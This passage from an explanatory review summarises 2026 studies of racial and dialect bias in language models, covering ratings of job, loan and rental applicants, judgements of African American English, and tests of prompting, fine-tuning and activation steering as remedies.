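*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found no such interaction. Six models rated job adverts while playing applicants of different races and genders. Adverts with subtly exclusionary wording scored an average of 6.78 out of 10 for Black men and 6.80 for Black women, lower than for any other racial group. The task measured how appealing a job seemed to an imagined applicant, so it tests how models treat Black men less directly.

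### Newer models and possible remedies

More recent tests that state a person's race or give a name show little sign of a penalty for Black people. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate loan, job and home rental applications that stated the applicant's race and gender. On a 100-point scale, Black applicants scored between 0.9 and 1.6 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants. For loans, however, Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants lower.

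*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Törnberg's models showed a dialect penalty even though they favoured Black names when judging hireability, which is a reason not to take this result as evidence that the penalty has gone.

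When Kondapally and colleagues showed models the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet side by side instead of separately, the gaps between the models' judgements of the two versions generally grew, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. A system that ranks posts or applicants against each other may therefore be more biased than one that scores them separately.

Telling the models which dialect a text was in widened the side-by-side gaps further in two of the three. Sap and colleagues had found that similar information led crowdworkers to rate AAE tweets as less offensive. The crowdworkers also received advice about the dialect and were judging something different, so the two results don't directly conflict. But a team can't assume that instructions that help human annotators will also help a language model.

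Kondapally and colleagues tried two remedies. When they asked a model to rate the dialects fairly, many of the gaps shrank, but the results varied with the wording of the request and between runs. They also trained a small Llama model to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others. The gap for aggression widened when the model rated tweets separately and narrowed when it compared them.

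*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal calculations while it runs. All six models tended to prefer an SAE continuation even after a sentence in AAE. Steering changed this preference more than prompting or extra training did. The experiment measured only which wording a model prefers, so steering might not change whether a model labels a text "angry" or "toxic".
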